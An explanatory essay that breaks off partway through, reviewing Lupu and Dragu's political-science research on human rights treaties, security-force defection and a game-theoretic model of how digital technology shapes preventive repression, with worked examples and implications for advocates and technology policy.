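# Yonatan Lupu on digital authoritarianism and the future of human rights law and advocacy

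## Lupu's earlier findings on what restrains repression, 2013 to 2018

Yonatan Lupu is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies when law, particularly human rights law, restrains governments. According to his July 2020 curriculum vitae, he received a law degree from Georgetown in 2002 and practiced at a Washington firm until 2008, before earning a doctorate from the University of California, San Diego, in 2012. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021), published in the journal *International Organization*, Lupu and Tiberiu Dragu, a political scientist at New York University, studied how authoritarian governments use digital technology to monitor, censor and control people. They built a game-theoretic model, a mathematical account of how two sides act when each considers what the other will do. They argued that better technology leads authoritarian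 governments to do more to stop opponents from organizing, and makes those efforts more likely to succeed. Shootings and mass arrests might then become rarer, because fewer protests would take place.

By 2021 Lupu had spent years studying what restrains governments, and two of his conclusions bear directly on that argument. In 2013 he argued that courts can enforce a human rights treaty when someone can bring them evidence. In 2018 he and Dragu argued that soldiers may refuse to repress a crowd when they expect other soldiers to refuse. A government that stops its opponents early and quietly may escape both restraints by leaving courts little evidence of abuse and avoiding a street confrontation in which soldiers could refuse.

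### Kinds of repression, kinds of rights

Dragu and Lupu define preventive repression as what a government does to reduce the risk that opposition groups will threaten its power, including by organizing public dissent. Surveillance and censorship are typical forms. Reactive repression comes after opponents have mobilized, typically through mass arrests and firing on protesters. The distinction depends on timing and matches the degree of violence only loosely, since a government can murder an organizer before any protest begins. Still, Dragu and Lupu observe that the worst violence, such as mass atrocities, tends to be reactive, while preventive repression tends to be less violent, especially when it works. They note that most human rights scholarship, including their own 2018 article, deals with reactive repression.

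Scholars also sort abuses by the right violated. Physical integrity rights, which Lupu calls personal integrity rights in his 2013 article, protect people from killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment. In a disappearance, state agents seize a person and then deny holding them. The freedoms of speech, association, assembly and religion form a separate group of civil rights, and a government can violate all of them without touching anyone.

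Outsiders have few direct ways to stop either sort of abuse. A familiar one is naming and shaming, which means publicizing abuses so that a government loses reputation, aid or support. It depends on somebody finding out what happened and convincing others. Courts face a stricter version of the same difficulty.

### Courts and the price of evidence

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), the main United Nations treaty on these rights, covers physical integrity and the freedoms of speech, association, assembly and religion. In *Best Evidence*, Lupu (2013) looked to independent domestic courts to hold governments to the treaty after they ratify it. Independent judges can rule against the government, but Lupu argued that courts also have to overcome a shortage of information.

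Courts may lack sufficient evidence for two reasons. Admissible evidence is harder to produce for some abuses than for others, and the evidence produced may not meet the standard of proof, the degree of certainty the law requires before a court may rule against the accused. Common-law courts, for instance, require proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict a person of a crime, but decide most civil suits on the balance of probabilities. Lupu claims that ratification improves a government's conduct only when evidence is easy to produce and the standard of proof is low.

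The two groups of rights should then fare differently because some violations are easier to prove than others. An official who closes a newspaper usually leaves a written order and an angry editor, and the government may not even deny the closure, so the argument in court is over whether it was lawful. Torture happens in a closed room, where the victim may be the only witness besides the torturers, and disappearance removes the victim as well. Lupu cites a study of unidentified burials in Guatemala between 1977 and 1986 that was published in 2008, more than twenty years after the last of those deaths. Political imprisonment fits this pattern less neatly, since the state often admits that it holds the prisoner, but its motive is hard to prove.

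To test the claim, Lupu examined whether governments that committed themselves to the ICCPR came to respect these rights more. Countries that ratify may already be more inclined to respect rights, so simply comparing them with countries that do not ratify would be misleading. He therefore used propensity-score matching, which estimates how likely each country was to ratify based on its measured traits, then compares countries that ratified with countries that were similarly likely to ratify but did not. Suppose two countries each had a 60 percent chance of joining and only one joined. If that country later treats its newspapers better than the other does, the treaty is a more credible cause than it would be if the two had been very different from the start.

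Lupu found that commitment to the ICCPR led to a statistically significant improvement in governments' respect for the freedoms of speech, association, assembly and religion. He did not find that ratification reduced violations of personal integrity rights, namely torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment.

Lupu's theory predicts this divide between abuses that are easy to prove and those that are hard to prove, while two other explanations do not. If governments had signed the treaty and then ignored it, neither group of rights should have improved. If only well-meaning governments had signed, both groups should have looked better among the signatories.

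It does not settle the matter, however. Governments may instead cling to torture and killing because they value these methods more than censorship when their survival is at stake. Matching also corrects only for measured traits, so a government that ratifies because it has just decided to loosen censorship will look in the data like one that the treaty changed. Abuses that judges cannot see are also hard to see for the people who rate countries' human rights records, so a real improvement in the treatment of prisoners could go unrecorded.

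The freedoms that improved are the ones that preventive repression usually attacks. In the years Lupu studied, law was most effective at restraining censors and officials who banned meetings, provided that evidence against them remained easy to obtain. Covert digital surveillance may make that evidence harder to obtain.

### Soldiers and what they expect of one another

The people who would have to carry out killings can sometimes stop them, even when courts cannot. Dragu and Lupu (2018), in *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, modelled the moment when dissent has grown strong enough to threaten a regime, which is also when the potential for abuse is greatest. They showed that repression can then become a coordination game among the leader's agents, in which each person does best by matching what the others do, as drivers do when they keep to the same side of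 the road.

Lupu described the agent's position for general readers in *Following orders*, an essay on the human rights website OpenGlobalRights. A soldier whose unit is ordered to fire on a mass protest has strong reason to do what the others do, whatever he thinks of the order. If they fire and he does not, the protest will probably fail, the regime will survive and he may be shot himself. If he fires and they refuse, the regime may fall, and the crowd may attack him or the new regime may put him on trial.

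This example makes the condition exact, using invented numbers that do not come from Dragu and Lupu's model. Two soldiers must each decide at the same time, and the table shows the payoff to one of them.

| | The other soldier refuses | The other soldier obeys |
|---|---|---|
| **He refuses** | 1 | −3 |
| **He obeys** | −1 | 1 |

Let *q* be this soldier's estimate of the chance that the other will refuse. Refusing is worth *q* − 3(1 − *q*) on average, or 4*q* − 3. Obeying is worth −*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 − 2*q*. Refusing is better only if 4*q* − 3 > 1 − 2*q*, which means *q* must exceed two thirds. A soldier who has no idea what the other will do, and so puts the chance at one half, obeys.

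Yet the game has two stable outcomes. If both refuse, each gets 1 and neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true if both obey. Whether the result is a massacre or a mutiny therefore depends on the soldiers' beliefs about each other, not on their preferences.

In this game, a soldier's best choice depends on the size of the protest. Against a small crowd, a few obedient soldiers are enough to keep the regime in power, and it can then punish those who held back, so each soldier does best to obey whatever he expects the others to do. Against a very large crowd, the outcome depends on how many soldiers obey. According to Dragu and Lupu, a leader who expects agents to disobey is less likely to order repression. Expected disobedience can therefore restrain repression without anyone visibly disobeying, which makes the effect hard to measure.

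Dragu and Lupu call this mechanism the logic of expectations, and they add it to two that human rights scholars already recognized. Under the logic of consequences, people refrain from abuse because they fear punishment, and under the logic of appropriateness, they refrain because they think it is wrong.

Suppose the soldier believes that firing on civilians is wrong, and that guilt lowers his payoff by 1 whenever he obeys. To refuse, he now needs to see only a one-half chance that the other soldier will refuse, rather than two thirds. If guilt lowers his payoff by more than 4, he refuses even when he is certain that the other will fire. Few people may have convictions that strong, and Lupu warns in his OpenGlobalRights essay that deeply held norms may not be enough when a soldier expects others not to share them.

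As Lupu points out, a regime that survives is unlikely to prosecute its own troops for following its orders, so a soldier risks a trial mainly if the others refuse and the regime falls. A penalty of 1 that applies only in that case lowers the threshold to four sevenths, or about 57 percent, and a larger penalty lowers it further. But no penalty deters a soldier from obeying if he is sure that the other soldier will obey, because he is then also sure that there will be no trial.

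Under the logic of expectations, a soldier who has no scruples about firing and no fear of a court may still refuse to fire because he believes that his comrades have such scruples or fears. A norm or a law can therefore restrain even people whom it does not influence directly.

Research on security-force defection, in which soldiers or police refuse an order to repress or change sides, lends this picture some support. Gallopin, whose work on mutinies appears in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice*, suggests that the crucial trigger of a dictator's fall may lie more in the fast-moving uprising itself than in old discontents. Soldiers and officers want to survive and to avoid killing one another, so a relatively small number of people who act decisively can shape what everyone else expects and lead others to follow. They can lead others into repression as easily as into defection,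 which is consistent with the two stable outcomes in the example. However, cases of mutiny can't be used to estimate how often soldiers waver in uprisings where nobody mutinies.

Soldiers also have more than two options. Pion-Berlin (2022), in *Military Dissent and Protest*, notes that armies resist orders by staying in their barracks or avoiding direct clashes with civilians. This is presumably safer than openly refusing. In the example, if the soldier loses 1 instead of 3 by hanging back when the other obeys, he needs to see only a one-half chance that the other will hang back too.

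Dragu and Lupu conclude that the logic of expectations has the greatest potential in "anocracies", regimes between democracy and autocracy, and they relate this to why legal rules might be especially effective there. The reason is probably that expectations in such regimes are unsettled, though this is conjecture. In a firm autocracy, a soldier might put the chance that his comrade refuses at 10 percent, and a new law or a campaign that raised it to 25 percent would not change what he does. In a secure democracy, soldiers may already be so confident that others would refuse that no leader would give the order. In an anocracy, a soldier might put the chance at 60 percent, and a rise to 70 would take it past the two-thirds mark.

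### Advice to advocates, and how rulers counter it

In his OpenGlobalRights essay, Lupu wrote that advocates usually try to persuade people that abuse is wrong or will be punished. He said they could also try to change what government agents believe about their peers, by convincing soldiers that other soldiers object to abuses or expect legal sanctions for them. He suggested that publicizing cases of disobedience in the security forces may be especially effective.

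The aim is to make respect for rights a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a choice that people make because they expect others to make it. In 1960 Schelling wrote that he had asked his students where in New York City they would go to meet someone without having agreed on a place. The most common answer was Grand Central Terminal. Students chose it because they thought the other person would expect them to go there, even if it was no better than other places.

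Advice of this kind is hard to combine with naming and shaming, and the two can even work against each other. A campaign that shames a government gathers evidence of abuse and shows it to voters, donors and foreign governments, while a campaign to change what troops expect of their peers has to show them evidence of restraint. A report that troops in one city fired on a crowd embarrasses the government, but troops in the next city may also learn from it that their peers obey orders. Lupu's essay does not discuss this risk, though it follows from his argument.

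Lupu writes that authoritarian leaders seem to grasp the logic of expectations intuitively and organize their forces so that disobedience does not become focal. Saddam Hussein kept multiple layers of security forces in Iraq. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad created a housing complex for military officers in a suburb of Damascus, which among other things could keep advocates' messages from reaching them. Both rulers may have had other motives, such as guarding against coups, so the examples are better evidence that rulers can block the mechanism than that they acted out of fear of it. Lupu acknowledges that the logic of expectations does not directly solve the problem of getting information to the right audience.

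## The 2021 model of digital technology and repression

Dragu and Lupu's 2021 model covers an earlier stage of conflict than their 2018 model, which begins with a crowd already in the street. In the 2021 model, opponents are still trying to organize and the government is trying to stop them. By 2021, writers had argued for more than a decade over whether digital technology helps governments or their opponents.

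### The dispute over digital technology

Larry Diamond, a political scientist at Stanford, gave the optimists their slogan in his 2010 paper *Liberation Technology*. He used the phrase for any information and communication technology that can expand political, social and economic freedom. Diamond thought the internet and mobile phones were well suited to grassroots organizing because they let large numbers of people reach one another quickly. Radio and television, by contrast, carry messages one way, from a few stations that a government can control. The Arab uprisings of 2011, in which protesters coordinated through social media, seemed to support his view.

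Evgeny Morozov, a writer from Belarus, had trained bloggers and activists across the former Soviet Union and came away doubtful. In *The Net Delusion*, a 2011 talk at the Carnegie Council, he said that Iran's state-owned news agencies had republished photographs and videos that protesters posted online in 2009. The agencies circled unidentified faces in red and asked readers to report anyone they recognized. The government also studied Facebook and Twitter to learn which activists knew each other and who supported them from abroad.

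The two camps were closer than their slogans suggest. Diamond wrote that autocrats were learning to master the same tools, and Morozov saw nothing wrong with using the internet to promote democratic values, but they disagreed about whether it helped activists or autocrats more. In *Empowering activists or autocrats?* (2015), Rød and Weidmann examined this question using data on authoritarian regimes from 1993 to 2010. Regimes that censored the press heavily were more likely to expand internet access, as the pessimists would expect, but the internet had no detectable effect on movement toward democracy. The second result could mean that the internet made no difference, or that it helped the opposition in some countries and the government in others, so that the effects cancelled out.

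Dragu and Lupu call one camp's claim the mobilization effect: digital technology makes it easier for opponents to organize, as when activists arrange a protest on social media instead of door to door. They call the other camp's claim the preventive control effect: the technology makes it easier for a government to stop opponents, for instance by tracking phones or using malware to switch on a laptop's webcam. The same phone can have both effects, since activists can use it to call people to a meeting and police can use it to locate them. Dragu and Lupu criticized earlier work for weighing these effects separately, although each side acts on what it expects the other to do.

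### How the game works

The game has two players, an authoritarian government and an opposition group. The government chooses how much effort, *r*, to put into preventive repression. The opposition chooses how much effort, *p*, to put into organizing protests, strikes or riots. They choose at the same time, because in practice neither can see clearly what the other is doing.

Let S(*r*) be the chance that the government stops the group before it can organize. Let G(*p*) be the chance that a group that escapes goes on to bring the government down. More effort raises each chance. The government falls only if the group both escapes and succeeds, so the probability of its downfall is

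[1 − S(*r*)] G(*p*).

If the government has a 40 percent chance of stopping the group, and a group that escapes has a 50 percent chance of winning, the government has a 30 percent chance of falling (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3).

The government's payoff is 1 if it survives and 0 if it falls, minus the cost of its repression. The opposition's payoff is 1 if the government falls and 0 if it survives, minus the cost of organizing. Each additional unit of effort costs either side more than the one before. The level of technology, *t*, enters the model only through these costs. A higher *t* lowers both the total and the marginal cost of a given amount of repression or organizing.

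Suppose the government expects a weak opposition group that would have a 10 percent chance of toppling it if not stopped. Raising the chance of stopping that group by 10 percentage points reduces the government's risk of being toppled by only one point. If the group would have a 50 percent chance, the same effort reduces the risk by five points. The government therefore represses more when it expects more dissent.

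The opposition, by contrast, does less when it expects more repression. Its work on a protest is wasted if the police break up the group first, so an hour of organizing is worth half as much when the chance of avoiding this drops from 80 percent to 40 percent.

Because one side's response rises and the other's falls, only one pair of choices leaves each side doing the best it can given what the other does. Such a pair is called a Nash equilibrium, and Proposition 1 states that the game has exactly one, in which neither side randomizes. Unlike in the soldiers' game, expectations can settle on only this equilibrium, so Dragu and Lupu could ask how it changes as technology improves.

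### What changes as technology improves

According to Proposition 2, preventive repression always rises with *t*, while the opposition's effort may rise or fall. Dragu and Lupu prove this with calculus in an online appendix, but a shorter argument shows why repression cannot fall. If repression fell as *t* rose, the opposition would face less repression and find organizing easier, so it would do more. The government would then face more dissent and find repression easier, so it would repress more, which contradicts the assumption that repression fell.

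Digital technology encourages the opposition by making it easier to organize, but the prospect of more repression also discourages it. Dragu and Lupu call this discouragement a chilling effect. It outweighs the encouragement when technology eases repression much more than it eases organizing, or when the government reacts strongly to any increase in dissent.

Since repression rises with *t*, so does the chance that the government suppresses the opposition while it is still forming (Proposition 3). Dragu and Lupu infer that, all else equal, groups like Solidarity, which opposed Poland's Communist government, become less likely to emerge as technology advances. They say the same of the April 6 Youth Movement, which planned the first mass protests leading to the fall of Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, in 2011. The proposition concerns only whether such groups emerge, and those that do may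 be more likely to win.

Proposition 4 concerns the government's payoff, which depends on both its survival and the cost of repression. If the opposition's effort falls as *t* rises, the government always gains. If the opposition's effort rises with *t*, the government gains only when its savings on repression outweigh the added threat to its survival.

Better technology may make the government more or less likely to survive. The probability of downfall is the opposition's chance of escaping, which falls as *t* rises, multiplied by its chance of winning afterwards, which may rise or fall. Dragu and Lupu concluded that the relationship between technology and survival probably changes direction at some point, whereas optimists and pessimists had both tended to assume that it ran in only one direction.

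### A worked example

To show such a reversal, Dragu and Lupu chose the simplest functions that satisfy their assumptions. They set S(*r*) = *r* and G(*p*) = *p*, with costs of *r*²/2*t* for the government and *p*²/2*t* for the opposition, so doubling *t* halves the cost of any level of effort.

The government's best choice is then *r* = *tp*, and the opposition's is *p* = *t*(1 − *r*). At *t* = 1, a government that expected *p* to be 0.8 would choose an *r* of 0.8, but the opposition would answer that with only 0.2. The two choices agree only when both are 0.5. Solving the equations for any *t* gives

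*r* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t*/(1 + *t*²),

and the probability of downfall is *t*/(1 + *t*²)². The table shows what these formulas yield at five levels of technology.

| Technology (*t*) | Preventive repression (*r*) | Opposition effort (*p*) | Chance of downfall | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
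| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.76 |

As technology advances, the government's chance of downfall rises until *t* is the square root of one third, or about 0.58, and then declines. The opposition's effort keeps rising until *t* = 1. Between those two points, the government becomes safer even though its opponents work harder, because their chance of escaping drops from 0.75 to 0.50, while their chance of winning if they escape rises only from 0.43 to 0.50.

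In the published article, Dragu and Lupu describe the turning point differently. They write that beyond it the chilling effect leads the opposition to reduce its effort, so that more repression and less dissent both make downfall less likely. Under their formula for *p*, however, the opposition reduces its effort only above *t* = 1. Between 0.58 and 1, downfall becomes less likely solely because repression increases. The error does not affect the propositions or the position of the peak, but it means that a country could have passed the turning point even while dissident activity was still growing.

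The same part of the example illustrates a warning that Dragu and Lupu give about evidence. A researcher who studied only groups that had managed to organize would see their success rate rise from 43 to 50 percent and conclude that technology had weakened the government. The researcher would miss that the government's overall risk had fallen from 32 to 25 percent, because the data would leave out the groups it had kept from organizing.

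The last column shows the government's payoff, which also accounts for the resources it uses to stay in power. Just after the risk peaks, the government becomes safer, but its payoff keeps falling because it is putting more into repression. The payoff is lowest near *t* = 0.75 and then rises. At first it rises while the opposition's effort is still increasing, which is the less obvious case in Proposition 4. A government that starts at *t* = 0.25 does not regain its original payoff until *t* reaches about 2.1.

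### What the model leaves out

Dragu and Lupu derived the propositions from their assumptions and did not test them against data, but they noted that Proposition 2 fits the decline in internet freedom that Freedom House, an American democracy organization, had recorded by 2016. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, report that Freedom House has now found a decline for the sixteenth year in a row.

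This is weak support, because many other explanations would predict the same trend. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) describes new barriers from governments "across the ideological spectrum", but the model is about authoritarian governments. Iran imposed the longest nationwide shutdown that Freedom House has recorded, but during demonstrations and then foreign military strikes, after preventive repression had failed.

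Individual cases are also hard to interpret. Dragu and Lupu (2022), in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, contrast Mubarak's government, which was not very good at digital surveillance and censorship, with that of Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, which learned from its failure. They suggest that preventive repression may be part of the reason Egypt had seen no movement since then comparable to the one that ousted Mubarak. But Egyptian security forces also killed hundreds of people while clearing protest camps in Cairo in August 2013, and the memory of those killings could keep people at home even without surveillance.

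Technology in the model is a single number, *t*, with no unit, so nobody can say whether a given country stands at 0.4 or at 2, and the prediction about its government's survival depends on that value. An increase in *t* also improves both sides' tools at once, though activists often see how a new application could be useful before officials do. Dragu and Lupu allow for such lags by solving two more versions of the model in which technology helps only one side, and preventive repression rises in both versions.

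All three versions assume that technology never raises the government's cost of repression, but strong encryption might. If, in the example, a higher *t* raised the government's costs in the same proportion as it cut the opposition's, repression would stay at 0.5 whatever the level of technology. The chance of downfall would then be *t*/4, rising steadily up to *t* = 2, where the opposition is certain to win if it escapes repression. The claim that preventive repression always increases therefore depends on whether new technology, on the whole, makes people easier to watch.

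The model also simplifies the players. The government is a single actor, with no rival factions and no generals who might change sides. Dragu and Lupu acknowledge that leaders must pay their agents and bear losses when those agents fail them, but the model includes this only as a cost and does not separately represent what soldiers expect of one another. It has no foreign governments that sell surveillance equipment, shelter exiles or impose sanctions. The opposition values victory equally however harshly the government treats it, so the model leaves out the anger that repression can provoke.

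The model also omits reactive repression, since the game includes no decision to shoot or arrest a crowd. The suggestion that such violence may decline is therefore an inference from the model's results rather than a result itself.

The government also cannot choose to conceal what it does. In the appendix, Dragu and Lupu analyze a version in which the government moves first and the opposition receives an imperfect signal of how much repression it has chosen. The outcome is the same, however small the error in the signal. The opposition has already worked out what the government will do, so it attributes any surprising signal to error. The government knows this, so it gains nothing from a show of force.

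If the opposition in the example could see repression exactly, then at *t* = 1 the government would choose a repression level of 0.67 instead of 0.50, because visible repression would also deter people from organizing. Its chance of falling would drop from 0.25 to 0.11. A government may therefore have good reason to care how much its opponents can see, but in the appendix the error in the signal is fixed. Dragu and Lupu left to later work the question of why governments hide some repression, such as digital surveillance, and advertise other kinds, such as the soldiers who fill public places on the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings.

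## What Dragu and Lupu conclude for law, advocacy and technology policy

A government that prevents protests from forming may kill fewer protesters even if it is as willing to kill as before. Dragu and Lupu therefore warn against crediting every decline in violent abuse to human rights norms and treaties. "If no protester is shot because there are no protests," they write, society would have to judge whether the human rights regime has succeeded or failed.

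### Why violent abuse might decline

In their 2022 article, Dragu and Lupu apply this reasoning to China and Sisi's Egypt. China has had no recent massacre of protesters on the scale of Tiananmen Square, perhaps because the government prevents mass mobilization so effectively. Most Chinese protests are short, involve dozens or a few hundred people, and target local officials rather than the regime. Dragu and Lupu present prevention as one possible cause of declining violence that may operate alongside norms and law.

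Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) recount in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that protests against covid restrictions broke out across China in November 2022, with people holding up blank sheets of paper. The government eased the restrictions and detained or pressured some of the participants. Prevention had failed, yet no massacre followed, so prevention cannot be the only thing that keeps such killings rare in China. Surveillance may have helped in another way, since police who can identify protesters afterwards have less need to shoot at them during the protest.

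The worldwide decline that Dragu and Lupu set out to reinterpret is disputed. Scholars rate countries using annual reports by monitors such as Amnesty International, and those ratings had shown little improvement over several decades. In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that the monitors had become stricter, which hid real progress. Suppose a country's police tortured 200 prisoners in 1980 and 50 in 2010, but monitors documented 20 cases in each year because they looked harder in 2010. The rating would stay the same although torture had fallen by three quarters. Fariss built a statistical model that let the standard behind such ratings change over time, while holding constant the standard for records of mass killing. Its estimates showed respect for physical integrity rights improving.

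Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, objected that the model gave too much weight to rare mass killings and too little to common abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. They replaced all the data on lesser abuses with random numbers and got the same improving trend. When they gave every indicator similar influence, the improvement disappeared. Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, replied that they had misunderstood the changing standard, which concerns how monitors write their reports rather than how academics turn those reports into scores. He used simulations and further models to defend the trend.

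Much of the dispute is over whether mass killing and torture are measures of the same underlying thing. Dragu and Lupu don't need to settle that, because the abuses they expect prevention to reduce are the most violent ones. Timing is a bigger problem for them, because the data in Fariss's 2014 article end in 2010, which means much of the improvement came before governments had cheap digital surveillance. Many mass killings also happen in civil wars, where stopping street protests would make little difference.

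More recent figures suggest the opposite. The Global Rights Project's *2025 Annual Report*, which uses a new measure of state-led atrocities, finds that they have increased over time and that 2022 had the most in forty years. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues count 33 countries where torture is getting substantially worse, and find that governments increasingly use it to suppress political opposition. In Iran, where the government had installed AI-driven street cameras, millions of people protested in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than thirty thousand people.

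This does not refute the 2021 model, which leaves out shootings, but it weakens the inference that better prevention will make violence rarer. Prevention can itself be violent. The UN human rights office estimates that about 950 human rights defenders, journalists and trade unionists were killed or forcibly disappeared in 2025, more than double the number a decade earlier, according to RTTNews' *Rights Defender Killings Hit Record High*. Better reporting may explain some of the increase, but killing organizers has long been a way to stop movements before they grow. The Global Rights Project also finds that arrests and raids often accompany digital controls. A government that reads more messages may find more people to arrest, and prisoners are the people most at risk of torture.

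Researchers could separate prevention from restraint by comparing violence with the number of protests. If a country goes from ten large protests and two shootings a year to five protests and one shooting, its police are as dangerous to a crowd as before. If it still has ten protests but only one shooting, norms or law may be part of the reason. This comparison could still mislead, because people may stay home for fear of being shot.

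The data for such work are also getting worse. According to Binghamton University's *New book offers a scientific look at global human rights* (2026), the US State Department no longer publishes the comprehensive reports at the core of CIRIGHTS, the largest human rights dataset. The department still covers torture and disappearances, but researchers do not yet know how much politics has distorted its accounts.

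### Law as a cost of repression

Dragu and Lupu treat stronger law as a lower *t* in the version of their game where technology helps only the government, rather than modeling law separately. They do this because legal constraints and punishments make repression harder, while a higher *t* makes it easier.

In their simple example, the government's cost in this version is *r*²/2*t* and the opposition's is *p*²/2, which *t* does not affect. The government's best choice is *r* = *tp* and the opposition's is *p* = 1 − *r*. Together these give

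*r* = *t*/(1 + *t*) and *p* = 1/(1 + *t*).

Suppose a law doubles the cost of any given amount of repression, which is the same as halving *t* from 2 to 1. Repression falls from 0.67 to 0.50 and the opposition's effort rises from 0.33 to 0.50. Dragu and Lupu observe that Courtenay Conrad and Emily Ritter also found less repression and more dissent when they studied international human rights law in their 2019 book *Contentious Compliance*.

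The law makes any given level of repression twice as burdensome for the government, but the government cuts repression by only a quarter. It would have cut repression by half if the opposition's effort had stayed at 0.33. Instead, the opposition takes advantage of the weaker repression to organize more, and the government responds to the greater threat. The government's chance of falling rises from 11 to 25 percent, and its payoff drops from 0.78 to 0.63. An authoritarian government therefore has good reason to obstruct such a law, even one it has signed.

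Dragu and Lupu suggest that international efforts to protect human rights may become especially important as technology advances. They list legal institutions, democracy assistance, conditional aid and economic ties, and normative pressure. In the example, however, the effect of such efforts shrinks as technology advances. When *t* is 8, a law that doubles the cost of repression reduces repression only from 0.89 to 0.80. To hold repression steady, the law would have to raise that cost as fast as technology lowers it.

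### Tools for activists and tools for police

Dragu and Lupu also examine a version in which technology helps only the opposition. They suggest that WhatsApp may come close to this, since it makes organizing easier but may give a government little it could not already get from the phone network. Automated facial recognition is closer to a technology that helps only the government, because activists have little use for it.

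The table applies their formulas to three tools, each of which halves the costs of the side it helps. The starting point is *t* = 1 because all versions of the model give the same result there.

| New tool | Preventive repression | Opposition effort | Chance of downfall | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Helps only the government | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
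| Helps only the opposition | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Helps both | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.76 |

Even a tool that helps only activists increases preventive repression, because the government expects more dissent, but it still leaves the government worse off. Dragu and Lupu prove that both results hold generally, and conclude that authoritarian governments will want to block such tools and allow those that help them maintain control. In 2022 they gave the example of Russia, which restricted Twitter and Facebook early in the war in Ukraine. They thought one likely purpose was to stop Russians from coordinating protests, though another was to limit outside news.

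They also conclude that governments able to choose among technologies in this way are more likely to stay in power. Their example supports this only at low levels of technology. If *t* starts at 0.25 for both sides, doubling it for both raises the government's chance of falling from 22 to 32 percent, while doubling it for the government alone lowers the chance to 20 percent. If *t* starts at 1, however, a government that admits only the tool for control has an 11 percent chance of falling, compared with 8 percent for one that admits a tool for both sides. It accepts the slightly greater risk because the tool for control lets it spend less on repression.

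Most technologies cannot be separated so easily, and blocking too many of them harms the ruler. Dragu and Lupu describe two "dictator's dilemmas". The first is that new technology brings economic growth, which can win a government support, but may also strengthen its opponents. The second is that a government that silences everyone cannot tell how many people oppose it. Augusto Pinochet, for example, was confident of winning the referendum he called on his rule in Chile in 1988, but he lost.

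A centralized, searchable network may ease both problems. Listening to every landline call would cost too much, and state television gives people no way to complain. Online, a government can search messages cheaply and remove selected ones. Dragu and Lupu cite research suggesting that the Chinese government tolerates some online criticism, which helps it gauge opinion, but censors posts that might lead to collective action. This implies that, for a government that pays for internet access abroad, the design of the network matters as much as the number of people connected.

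Dragu and Lupu make no recommendation about funding anti-censorship tools, but their model gives a reason for caution. In the table, the tool that helps only the opposition slightly reduces the government's chance of falling and, by the same formulas, the opposition's payoff, because the extra repression more than cancels the benefit. In this example, such a tool helps activists only where the government stops fewer than half of opposition groups. If *t* is 0.25 for both sides, doubling it for activists alone raises the government's chance of falling from 22 to 40 percent.

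A tool that also makes people harder to watch should do better, because it makes it harder for the government to respond. Anastasopoulos and Lian recommend funding end-to-end encryption, privacy-preserving protocols and anti-censorship software. By the model's logic, the case for encryption and privacy-preserving protocols is stronger when the aim is to protect organizers. The model does not account for other uses of anti-censorship software, such as reading foreign news.

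The argument for restricting surveillance exports is simpler. A tool that helps only the government increases repression and reduces dissent, with no benefit to activists. Equipment that both sides can use produces the most repression in the table, so it is no safer by this measure. But a restriction works only if it makes repression more expensive. Dragu and Lupu note that both companies and governments spread these technologies, and that China and Russia export them. If a buyer can get a similar system from another seller for slightly more, a ban by one country will change little.

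### What is left for advocates

The 2021 article mentions normative pressure only in its list of international efforts and treats the government's agents only as an expense. It does not analyze naming and shaming or security-force defection, so the consequences for advocates have to come from Lupu's earlier work.

As governments get better at preventing protests, fewer protests reach the point where soldiers must choose whether to obey orders to repress them. Lupu's advice to publicize disobedience in the security forces could even increase preventive repression, because a ruler who expects his troops to waver has more to fear from any group that manages to organize, and so has more reason to stop groups from organizing.

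Preventive repression still depends on people, including informers, censors and the officers who act on what a computer flags. In *Preventive Repression* (2019), Dragu and the political scientist Adam Przeworski modelled the problems such agents cause a ruler. Security agencies can use their position to gain political influence at his expense or to enrich themselves through corruption. Rulers have to control these agents, but an agent's disloyalty may do nothing for human rights. A censor's choice also differs from that of a soldier facing a crowd. If the censor quits, the ruler can replace him, and no crowd is waiting to see what his colleagues do. He can do more by leaking documents, even without knowing whether anyone else will join him.

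Leaks matter because advocates have little to publicize when surveillance is hidden. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that human rights enforcement often relies on observable violations, but that governments now use AI to deter or disable opponents before they need visible repression. They propose naming and shaming governments that use AI this way, and backing this up with sanctions. Advocates can also get evidence from the surveillance tools themselves, as Human Rights Watch did in 2019 when it reverse engineered an app that police used for mass surveillance in Xinjiang, in western China.

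However, publicity can also make people who learn that the police can read everything too afraid to organize, which helps the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore want advocates to publicize these systems' failures as well, such as mistaken identifications, so that people do not think the systems detect everything.

Courts may be able to do more than this suggests, since censorship and bans on meetings violate freedoms that governments respected more after ratifying the ICCPR. Covert surveillance is harder to prove, and its victims may never learn of it. It chiefly violates privacy, which the ICCPR also protects but Lupu did not test.

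The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) shows how a court can deal with such a shortage of evidence. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel, identified him within two days and arrested him at a metro station a week after his protest. He said officers told him that the metro's facial recognition cameras had identified him. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros, for failing to give notice of a demonstration.

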